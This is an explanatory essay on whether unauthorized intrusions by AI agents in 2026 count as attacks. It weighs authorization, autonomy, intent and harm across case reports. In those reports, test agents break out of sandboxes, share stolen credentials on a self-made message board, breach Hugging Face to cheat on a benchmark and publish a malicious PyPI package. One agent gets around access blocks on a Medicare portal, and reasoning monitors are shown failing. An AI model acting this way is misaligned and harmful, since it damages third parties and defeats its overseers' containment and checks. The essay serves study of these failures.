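# When an AI agent's unauthorized action counts as an attack

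## The question and the four criteria

An AI agent is an AI model that receives a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser and a command line, and chooses its own steps. During 2026, several agents entered computer systems without the owners' permission. Some were taking security tests, and others were doing ordinary research tasks. Developers, victims, lawyers and governments still disagree about whether to call these events attacks, crimes, accidents or faults in a test.

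One case shows why. On July 16, 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the industry, announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an "attacker" running a "campaign" through an autonomous agent. The company had rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intrusion came from its own models. Its staff had been testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and the models had left the test environment and gone into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's solutions. The security-monitoring group SANS ISC concluded in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that "there was no external adversary."

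Between those two dates, the public learned only who had been running the agents and for what purpose. The same agents had still reached the same data, and Hugging Face had the same cleanup to do. The dispute is over how much the new information should change what the break-in is called.

Official glossaries don't settle whether an attack requires malicious intent. The US Election Assistance Commission's *Common cybersecurity terminology* (2017) defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorized access to a system or to compromise it, but defines an attacker as a party who acts "with malicious intent". Under these definitions, there can be an attack without an attacker. The commission took them from different publications of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's own online glossary also has two definitions of a cyberattack, one that requires only an attempt at unauthorized access and another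 that requires "malicious activity".

So people who argue over a particular case usually ask more specific questions, such as whether anyone had permitted the entry, how much the agent decided for itself, what the agent and the people behind it intended, and what harm resulted. These criteria of authorization, autonomy, intent and harm often give conflicting answers, and they conflict in different ways in three more cases from 2026. In the PyPI incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, during a test. In the similar-name incident, Claude Opus 4.7, also under test, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In the Medicare portal incident, an OpenAI agent working on a research task, not a security test, got into non-public files on an Australian government statistics site.

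### Tests, sandboxes and missing safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, which may be more than it does in everyday use. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Another common format is the capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's account of the two Claude cases, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), explains that the model gets a fictional scenario, learns that secret information is hidden on another machine in the network, and has to break in and retrieve it by whatever method it finds. The exercise therefore includes an instruction to attack, which is harmless only as long as the target is fake.

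Testers rely on a sandbox to keep it that way. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems.

They also switch off some safeguards. Models on public sale usually run alongside classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. If a classifier stops the model halfway through a test, the tester learns how good the classifier is rather than how dangerous the model is. OpenAI gives roughly this reason in its technical report on the incident, saying it wants results that reflect a model's true capabilities so that it can design the safeguards before release. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without production classifiers and with models it had made less inclined to refuse cyber tasks. Anthropic dropped the classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept the models' own safety training. It concedes in its account that such testing is safe only if the containment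 holds.

The containment failed in different ways. OpenAI's sandbox had one deliberate opening, for installing software, and the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in it. In Anthropic's tests, a misunderstanding with an outside partner left a live internet connection, although the model had been told in its prompt that there was none. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* because, by Anthropic's account, its models had not "escaped" from anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave its agents open internet access on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some of them took sustained action against real people and organizations in July 2026.

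### Authorization: whose permission?

Unauthorized access means entry to a computer or its data without permission from whoever is entitled to give it, normally the computer's owner. At least three other parties also give permissions: the developer that trains the model, the evaluator that tests it and the user who sets the task. Much of the confusion comes from treating one party's permission as another's.

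The owners in the test cases had permitted nothing. What the evaluators had permitted is less clear. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, and the company considers attacking an external system consistent with the task it had set. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which would put the intrusion outside even the evaluator's permission. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not told its agents explicitly what they must not do on the internet. That omission may explain what the agents did, but it could not replace the owners' consent.

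Users usually can't grant permission on an owner's behalf either, though this is contested when the user has an account on the owner's system and sends an agent to use it. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been litigating that situation. JOLT Digest reports that a US district court sharply distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorization, and an appeals court then vacated the district court's order because it thought the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

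An agent can also exceed the authority its own user gave it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of this behavior, lists conditions that lead to it: an instruction with no clear stopping point, a phrase with two plausible readings, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The benchmark counts such actions as unauthorized whether or not they cause harm. This wrong is different from intrusion, and either can occur without the other. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted its user's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes the event in its catalog of agent failures. That agent defied its user but didn't break into any system. In the similar-name incident, the model gained access to a stranger's database while doing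 more or less what its testers asked.

### Autonomy: who picks the target, who picks the method

Scales of autonomy usually classify agents by the role left to a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels this way, based on the user's role. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, because the same model can wait for approval at every step or run alone for days. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most agents are not fully autonomous on such scales.

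For intrusions, it is more useful to make a coarser distinction, drawn from military writing, between choosing a target and choosing a method. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) defines an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that selects its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions against them, without a human approving each engagement. None of the four cases meets this definition, because it also requires a state to have authorized the deployment, but the distinction still applies to them.

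At the low end, a person picks the target and approves each action, and the software is clearly a tool. One step up is a capture-the-flag exercise that works as intended, where people choose the target and the agent chooses the method. The similar-name incident began as one of these, but the model could not reach the target the testers had named and went after the real company of that name instead. In the PyPI incident, the model chose the method and, in a sense, nobody chose the victims. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package, including one at a security company that, according to Anthropic, the model did not know existed. At Hugging Face, the agents chose both the target and the method. They inferred that the platform might hold the solutions and worked out a way in. The Medicare case seems to belong at this end too, since the user had asked about medicine spending and the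 agent, according to the AI Incident Database's summary, bypassed repeated access blocks while trying to answer.

In the catalog by Kumar and colleagues, real harm occurred in 8% of the records involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. They warn against concluding that more autonomy means more danger, because the catalog doesn't count how many systems of each kind were in use, and the records on autonomous systems come more often from accidents and real attacks than from laboratory demonstrations.

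A high grade also doesn't settle whether the action counts as an attack, because it makes the agent look more like an attacker and the company behind it less like one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says the legal difficulty is that the reported acts would ordinarily be prohibited if a human performed them, but no individual operator directed them.

### Intent: the agent's purpose and the people's state of mind

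An agent's apparent purpose is what observers can infer from its actions and its written reasoning. At Hugging Face, it is fairly easy to infer that the models were after test answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's post-mortem, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune (2026), which quotes him, goes too far with a heading to the effect that the AI did not know it was hacking, because OpenAI describes the models using stolen credentials and exploiting flaws to reach secret information. The immediate aim of those steps was to get in, and the further aim was a score. Whether the intrusion was "deliberate" depends on which aim one has in mind.

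In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, human annotators had to answer "yes" if the agent's reasoning suggested deliberate, goal-oriented action towards the harmful behavior, and "no" if the harm might have been an accidental error in pursuit of a benign objective. The Hugging Face models would be hard to classify under this rule, because they acted deliberately and in pursuit of a benign objective. Agreement among the annotators across all their judgments was 0.453, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers thought this was good enough for such a difficult task, but both people and the automatic grader struggled to judge whether a behavior was truly harmful.

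The law is mostly concerned with a separate matter, the state of mind of people and companies. An offense's mental element is the intention, knowledge or recklessness it requires. OpenAI's staff intended an aggressive test inside a closed environment. In *The five-day gap*, the legal technology analyst Neil Cameron calls the intrusion "an unplanned means the system selected for itself". *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, reserves "intentional harm" for cases where operators use an agent to cause the harm, not those where harm arises unexpectedly from a legitimate task.

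Whether an action counts as an attack depends a great deal on the humans behind it. The broadcaster KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, to suppose that a foreign state had intentionally done exactly the same things to the same company. He answered that "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".

### Harm: access, damage, cost and risk

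People interpret the criterion "Was anyone harmed?" in four ways. Access means that someone saw or copied something they should not have. Damage means that data or systems were altered, deleted or put out of service. Cost is what the owner spends on investigating and cleaning up, which can be large even when there is no damage. Risk is what might have happened, or still might.

Hugging Face suffered nearly every kind of harm to some degree. The agents reached internal datasets, service credentials and four private code repositories. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild machines, hire forensic specialists and work through a log of more than 17,000 events. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The Medicare agent wrote files to an internal server, which goes further than reading data but falls well short of sabotage.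 No personal Medicare information is known to have been accessed. AISI's case involved almost no harm beyond the risk itself. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the institute's finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 evaluation attempts, none of which succeeded or caused known harm.

Harm alone can't separate attacks from accidents, because failures without an adversary can also have serious consequences. Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures in which no adversary supplied the trigger, and in 87 of them a real party suffered a real consequence. That proportion is weak evidence of how often such failures do harm, since harmless ones seldom become public.

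### Three questions in one word

Some of the disagreement is not really disagreement, because "attack" can answer three different questions.

One criterion is what happened to the victim, regardless of anyone's motives. A householder who comes home to a forced lock and missing papers has had a break-in, and needs a new lock, whether the visitor was a burglar or a bailiff with the wrong address. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* uses "cyberattack" in roughly this sense, two days after OpenAI had explained that the whole event was a test. Investigators can use logs to establish most of what happened to the victim.

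Who is to blame for an agent's action is a separate question from what the action did. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) discusses blame in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, where he asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI and compares the case to the Morris Worm, the experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Anthropic also addresses blame when it describes its own incidents as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. It attributes the behavior largely to a test artifact, meaning a fault or feature of the test and not anyone's wish to intrude. That explanation could be entirely correct even if a company's credentials were stolen.

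Foresight also matters. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points to the May 2026 paper, written partly by OpenAI employees, that introduced ExploitGym. In the paper's tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.5, captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it captured the other 90 by exploiting a weakness other than the assigned one. So OpenAI had reason to expect that models would depart from the assigned route. It is less obvious that OpenAI had reason to expect them to enter another company's systems.

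What duties follow from the action? A driver who dents a parked car has to leave a name and number, however careful the driving was. After an intrusion, a company may have to notify customers, regulators and an insurer, and Cameron points out that many of these decisions depend on what kind of actor was responsible. Hugging Face had to make them before it could know who or what that actor was. The party that did know also has duties to consider. In the Medicare case, the known damage was slight, but the Australian prime minister still complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but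 not designed to identify or respond to an incident of this kind.

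## Case reports from security tests

Three of the four main cases happened during security tests: the Hugging Face intrusion, the PyPI incident and the similar-name incident. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies whose models carried out the intrusions. Those companies have more than once revised their accounts, changing both the facts and what they call them, so it matters which version a person relies on.

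### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI intended each agent taking the ExploitGym test to find a hidden answer, called the flag, working alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. The sandbox's only connection to the outside was through an internal service that fetched software packages from public registries for the agents.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been misusing the service since the spring. On May 8, during a training run, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through the service. On May 12, another agent left a note on the service asking for a file it needed, and within a day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI calls the result a "message board". By May 26, agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team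 noticed an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

On the same day, agents in an unrelated research run found six publicly exposed login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, which happened more than six weeks later.

On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' traffic knocked the service out. Responders found the compromise on July 5, took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI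 now concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

This history is relevant to what OpenAI could have foreseen. The ExploitGym paper had shown only that a model might capture a flag by an unintended route. By July 5, OpenAI's responders were dealing with a real system that agents had broken into, although it was OpenAI's own.

On July 8 the agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. On July 10 one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and posted them for the others, and on July 11 agents began running commands on the company's machines. In under 13 hours they went from access to one machine to administrative access across several clusters (groups of linked machines). By July 13 they had run code on 41 production workers, which process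 datasets for the live site, and had root access (full control) on at least one production node. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system.

Most of this was reading and copying, but the agents also made changes. They started their own programs on Hugging Face's clusters and opened a draft change to a private code repository, which never reached production. They also copied some private data into public datasets. According to the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier quotes, the customer content involved was limited to five datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark. Other outside parties also had grounds for complaint. OpenAI reported in a July 28 update that the agents used four accounts on four other services. The agents also took control of an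 application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and launched the intrusion from there.

Two models took part. The main one was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, and never meant to release it. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the commercial version played a smaller part.

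Much of the agents' effort could not have helped them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI explained in August that most of the agents had already obtained their flags by cheating. They kept looking for proper solutions because they had read that the published version of the test also checks whether a player used the intended weakness, but OpenAI's in-house version did not check this.

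Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, stopped it, and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether any OpenAI data was affected. On July 19 an alert went off at OpenAI because agents were by then attacking its own research systems, but at first nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI notified Hugging Face that day and told the public the next. Its first announcement includes the sentence "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." That is accurate, but the discovery came six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face had published an account of it.

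OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21 and a "warning shot" on August 26. Its technical report describes the models' actions as "unintended" and a byproduct of trying to solve the test, and also as the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". OpenAI evidently sees no contradiction in saying that the agents acted offensively when its staff did not intend them to.

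### Hugging Face before and after July 21

When Hugging Face published its first account on July 16, it assumed that somebody hostile was behind the agent. It did not know whether this person had bypassed the safety training of a commercial model or used an unrestricted open one, but wrote that "either way, the attacker was bound by no usage policy". But when the company's own staff asked commercial models to help analyze the intruder's commands, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

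Five days later, Hugging Face knew that the agent was OpenAI's. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The article adds that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

Delangue dropped the accusation of malice but kept calling the event an attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him that same week calling it "an attack unlike anything we've seen before". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, on July 25 he called it "the first autonomous agent cyber attack" and asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defense. TechSpot reported that he did not sue. In the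 company's full timeline, from the end of July, staff counted about 17,600 "attacker actions" but explained the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on a test. The programmer Willison linked to the timeline and called the event an "accidental cyberattack".

Delangue's statement about intent is weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff had in mind. He made it a day after learning who was responsible, long before either company had finished investigating, and the companies were already working together. OpenAI's announcement included a message of thanks from him, and OpenAI had given his company access to models without the restrictive filters. The statement does show that the victim, once it knew who was responsible, used "attack" to describe what had happened to its machines, regardless of anyone's motives.

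### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents. It notified the affected organizations on July 27. On July 30, it reported that the two it could reach had noticed nothing and that it was still trying to contact the third. In August it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

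All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that designs security evaluations. In each one, the model was falsely told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic also didn't give the models a scope, which is the list of systems a tester is permitted to touch. A model that acted outside the exercise therefore broke no explicit instruction.

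In the similar-name incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs of the same exercise. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic rated in July as the most serious harm of the three. In September, Anthropic published a longer alignment assessment, a study of how far the models had behaved as it intended. The assessment added to the July account that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so the case involved damage as well as improper access. In all four runs, the model recognized at some point that the company was real, but this never led it to stop.

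The PyPI incident took Claude Mythos 5 far longer. It reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, and within about 40 more it had decided to publish a malicious package. It spent most of the run trying to open an account to publish from. At one point it looked for money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for a phone number that it thought it needed for registration. The package was online for about an hour. Anthropic now believes that all 15 of the systems that ran it belonged to security companies, which install new packages in closed environments to check them for malware. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. When the session timed out, the model was preparing another malicious package.

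The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic has not named. When it could not reach its assigned target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's online application. Later in the run, it worked out that the application was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic has disclosed much less about the January incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's preliminary view is that this case is no more severe than the other three. The inability to abort is odd, though, and worth knowing more about, because an agent that tries to stop but has no way to do so raises a different question about the test than one that never tries.

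### From "operational failure" to misalignment

In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the setup, using the label "harness and operational failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and surroundings. Anthropic argued that the models had good reason to mistake real systems for simulated ones, since such exercises normally include realistic details and the company had told them there was no internet. But it admitted that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of failure, and that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went "fall short of ideal behavior".

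Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and also to two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September the company dropped its July label, called the models' actions "misaligned", and named the two issues "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

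The July label was based on the claim that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic's evidence was that Claude kept writing this in its reasoning. In September the company said it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements. By then it had tested Mythos 5 on edited versions of the recorded runs, and the model mostly continued even when there were stronger signs that the target was real.

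The models showed the two faults to different degrees. Anthropic faults Opus 4.7 mainly for recklessness, because it assumed that the company was a permitted target and almost never questioned this. Opus 4.7 didn't deceive itself about whether the company was real. The research model tested whether its surroundings were real but misread the results for a long time. Anthropic is most worried about Mythos 5, which ran no systematic test and explained away what it saw.

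Anthropic kept much of its July position in September, adding a second cause without withdrawing the first. It still believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. It also says that the models pursued no goals beyond the assigned task and never tried to hide what they had done, and it sees the faults as worse examples of known ones rather than a new kind.

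In its July account, Anthropic already wrote that Opus 4.7 "continued its attack" and called the PyPI incident an attack too. The company did not deny that its models had attacked people. It changed its mind only about how much of the fault lay in the model and how much in the test.

### Meta and the AI Security Institute

Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had inadvertently given a Meta model internet access. The model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". An Irregular spokesperson called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and denied that it involved a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Meta had said little about the harm, but Mann's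 *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had made changes to the victim's internal systems.

In a letter to Meta about the incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that the model "gained unauthorized internet access and autonomously hacked" an outside organization. The letter attributes the open connection to Irregular's misconfiguration, as Meta does, although the quoted phrase could suggest, if read alone, that the model had forced its way online.

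The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left the connection open and switched off some safety filters. AISI says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28 and traced them to agents in a routine cyber evaluation that had begun on July 25. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the institute's finding that 10 of the 122 runs produced 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't show which model had the higher rate, because they depend on how many runs each model had.

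In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to put pressure on the people running it. This attempt and the others failed, but the institute still calls the matter "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", in a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute describes what the agents did as "unsanctioned action", while the law firm writes of "cyber attacks". Either term would fit the Election Assistance Commission's glossary, under which an attempt is enough to count as an attack.

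### Barriers broken and barriers left open

In July Anthropic correctly pointed out a difference between its own cases and OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Claude had used "an open path".

| Case | How the agents got internet access | What they did outside | What the responsible body called it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Broke through a flaw in the package service | Took over production machines, copied private code and data | "Unprecedented cyber incident", later a "warning shot" |
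| Similar-name incident | Connection left open by mistake | Took credentials and user data, deleted records | Operational failure, later misalignment |
| PyPI incident | Connection left open by mistake | Published malware, entered a security company's database | Operational failure, later misalignment |
| Anthropic's research model | Connection left open by mistake | Broke into one company's application, then stopped | Operational failure, later misalignment |
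| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Connection left open by mistake | Broke into third parties' systems | Misalignment |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Connection left open by mistake | Broke into an unnamed company, reportedly altered its systems | Misconfiguration by a partner |
| AISI's tests | Connection left open on purpose | Made 19 attempts, none successful | "Serious security incident" |

Breaking through a barrier is good evidence that an agent knowingly exceeded its limits. OpenAI's agents met a restriction and worked to defeat it, and after OpenAI closed one route they found another. A misunderstanding about where the sandbox ended can't explain that behavior. Using an open connection is much weaker evidence, particularly when the tester has told the agent that no connection exists. Anthropic drew a practical lesson from this in August and now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions,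 such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the model finds a working connection, while the claim only turns out to be false.

But the contrast covers only the restrictions around the agent, and authorization depends on the victim's own access controls. In every case where the agents got in, they got past those controls too. The companies that Claude entered had some poor protections, including weak passwords, and Anthropic stresses that its models found no complex flaws. Even a weak password restricts access, though, and the owner of the company with the similar name had no part in the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

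The institute's tests also suggest that the false statement about internet access does not fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. That statement was a factor in the PyPI incident, but the institute's evaluation provided internet access by design, and Mythos 5 was still responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions. The institute had not specified what was forbidden, so the test may again be partly at fault. Even so, the model targeted third parties in two different tests set up by two different organizations.

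Calling OpenAI's barrier "broken" is a little generous to the company. TechSpot reported that some security researchers suspected early on that the real cause was a badly isolated test environment, and the technical report partly supports this. The agents used previously unknown flaws, which are hard to guard against. But they had already got out through the same service in May and taken it over in June, and OpenAI put a rebuilt version back into use within days.

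### What a developer can establish about itself

In July, the companies' own announcements were almost the only source of information. Two days after OpenAI's first announcement, the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing, and Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. The developers have since published a great deal, and how far to trust it depends on the kind of claim they are making.

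The companies that ran the agents are in a good position to say what they did because, unlike the victims, they hold the full record of every run. For the Hugging Face intrusion, Hugging Face also had its own platform logs and agent logs that it recovered while stopping the intrusion. Both companies found the same credentials and the same outside account in their evidence. The Record called their first descriptions of how the agents got in "materially different", but OpenAI's August report covers both. The core of the intrusion's timeline is among the best-supported facts about these cases.

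Anthropic's cases lack that check, because the victims it reached had noticed nothing until it contacted them. The account of the harm therefore comes almost entirely from the company that caused it, and the deleted records show that the first version of such an account can leave out something important. In Meta's case, the public doesn't know who the victim was.

Showing that nothing else happened is even harder for a developer. Anthropic's first search looked thorough but missed an incident. The second covered about 481 million transcripts, and a first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review for signs of trouble. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as bad, which is somewhat reassuring. But Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident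 as a simulation. A search that uses one model to read another's reasoning could fail in the same way.

Developers also make claims about what would have happened with their usual safeguards on. OpenAI says that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic said in July that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked its models' actions. Its tests found that the blocking filters of one public model, Claude Fable 5, would have stopped all three main incidents, while the system that checks autonomous actions in its coding product would have stopped two. These tests are useful, but the companies ran them on events they had already studied, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tuned its review of past runs with hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June OpenAI's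 staff received one and let the evaluation continue.

The companies' interests affect all of these accounts. OpenAI faced possible legal claims and hired outside lawyers, with the security firm CrowdStrike assisting them. Anthropic ended its July account with a list of differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of them flattering to Anthropic. The companies' admissions therefore deserve more weight than their excuses. OpenAI had little to gain by revealing the advice its on-call staff gave in June, nor did Anthropic by retracting its own explanation.

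Both companies brought in outsiders to examine the models' behavior. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research published a report on the OpenAI case on the same day OpenAI published its own. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, whom Anthropic allowed to share confidential information.

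## Case reports from ordinary tasks

The models in the security tests had instructions to break into something, which explains at least part of what followed. The agents in the Medicare portal incident, and in a series of smaller cases that became public in September and October 2026, had no such instructions. Most of these agents were looking up statistics on the real internet. They had no fictional scenario, so they had much less reason to mistake a real website for a simulated one.

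### The Medicare portal incident

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had a website where anyone could generate reports on Medicare services and spending on medicines. In June 2026 an OpenAI model was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI sets its models many research questions of this sort during training and evaluation, and expects them to answer from published statistics. OpenAI had trained the model, was running it and had set the task, so it was the developer, operator and user at once. The model was experimental and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the case, and *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes that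 account at length.

The model had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). It then got into the Medicare site at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian eastern time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to June 18, which was still the date in the United States. Albanese also said that the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests.

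OpenAI has given two differing accounts of what the agent reached. In an email to Services Australia on September 10, it wrote that the model could, without an account or password, get the server to run instructions submitted through the site's public reporting page. The model had used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list files, and create a small test file and read it back. OpenAI added that it had found no evidence of access to personal information or credentials. In its public statement of September 28, however, it said the model had retrieved credentials, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. The change matters because credentials can sometimes give access to other systems. OpenAI still says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

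### Three months from access to disclosure

OpenAI didn't notice the access when it happened. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, the company began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, and by August 12 its security team had written up the Medicare case. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, 83 days after the access.

The email went to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it until the daily inbox check the next afternoon. Staff spent several days checking it and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. They had help from the agency's penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The report reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The prime minister's office learned of it nine days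 after the email, and Albanese told the public at a press conference in New York on September 23.

The wording of OpenAI's notice may have caused some of that delay. The email disclosed that OpenAI's model had used the flaw, but it called the flaw a "security vulnerability", as a helpful outsider reporting one would. The agency's head of cybersecurity then told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", and his staff first had to find out whether it was real. PM&C later found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

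Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the delay occurred because the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned it is better to give partial information early, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon also agreed that without the email, the breach "might not have been discovered". The victim found out from the developer, as did the companies that Claude entered.

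### Did the agent need to hack anything?

Two days after Albanese's announcement, Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the agent might not have had to bypass any access restriction. His outlet, The Record, had examined old copies of the site in the Internet Archive. For over a decade the portal had required no login. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also turned on guest access, which signs in any visitor automatically. The site's code sent people looking for Medicare statistics to the guest entrance.

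The archive also suggested innocent explanations for other parts of the government's account. The same code listed the server's internal file paths for anyone to read, which might be what Albanese meant by "internal file names". He had also said that the agent wrote files to the server, but since at least 2018 the portal had been saving an image in a temporary folder each time a visitor asked for a chart.

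Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was "still unclear" whether the event "would constitute a hack in the normal sense of the term". He could not see why "an AI agent reading a website" was getting so much attention.

This doubt was reasonable on September 25. Neither side had released the agent's logs, Albanese had not described the technique, and OpenAI had admitted only that its models "took actions we did not intend". Alexander Martin made his own conclusion conditional on the archive evidence holding up.

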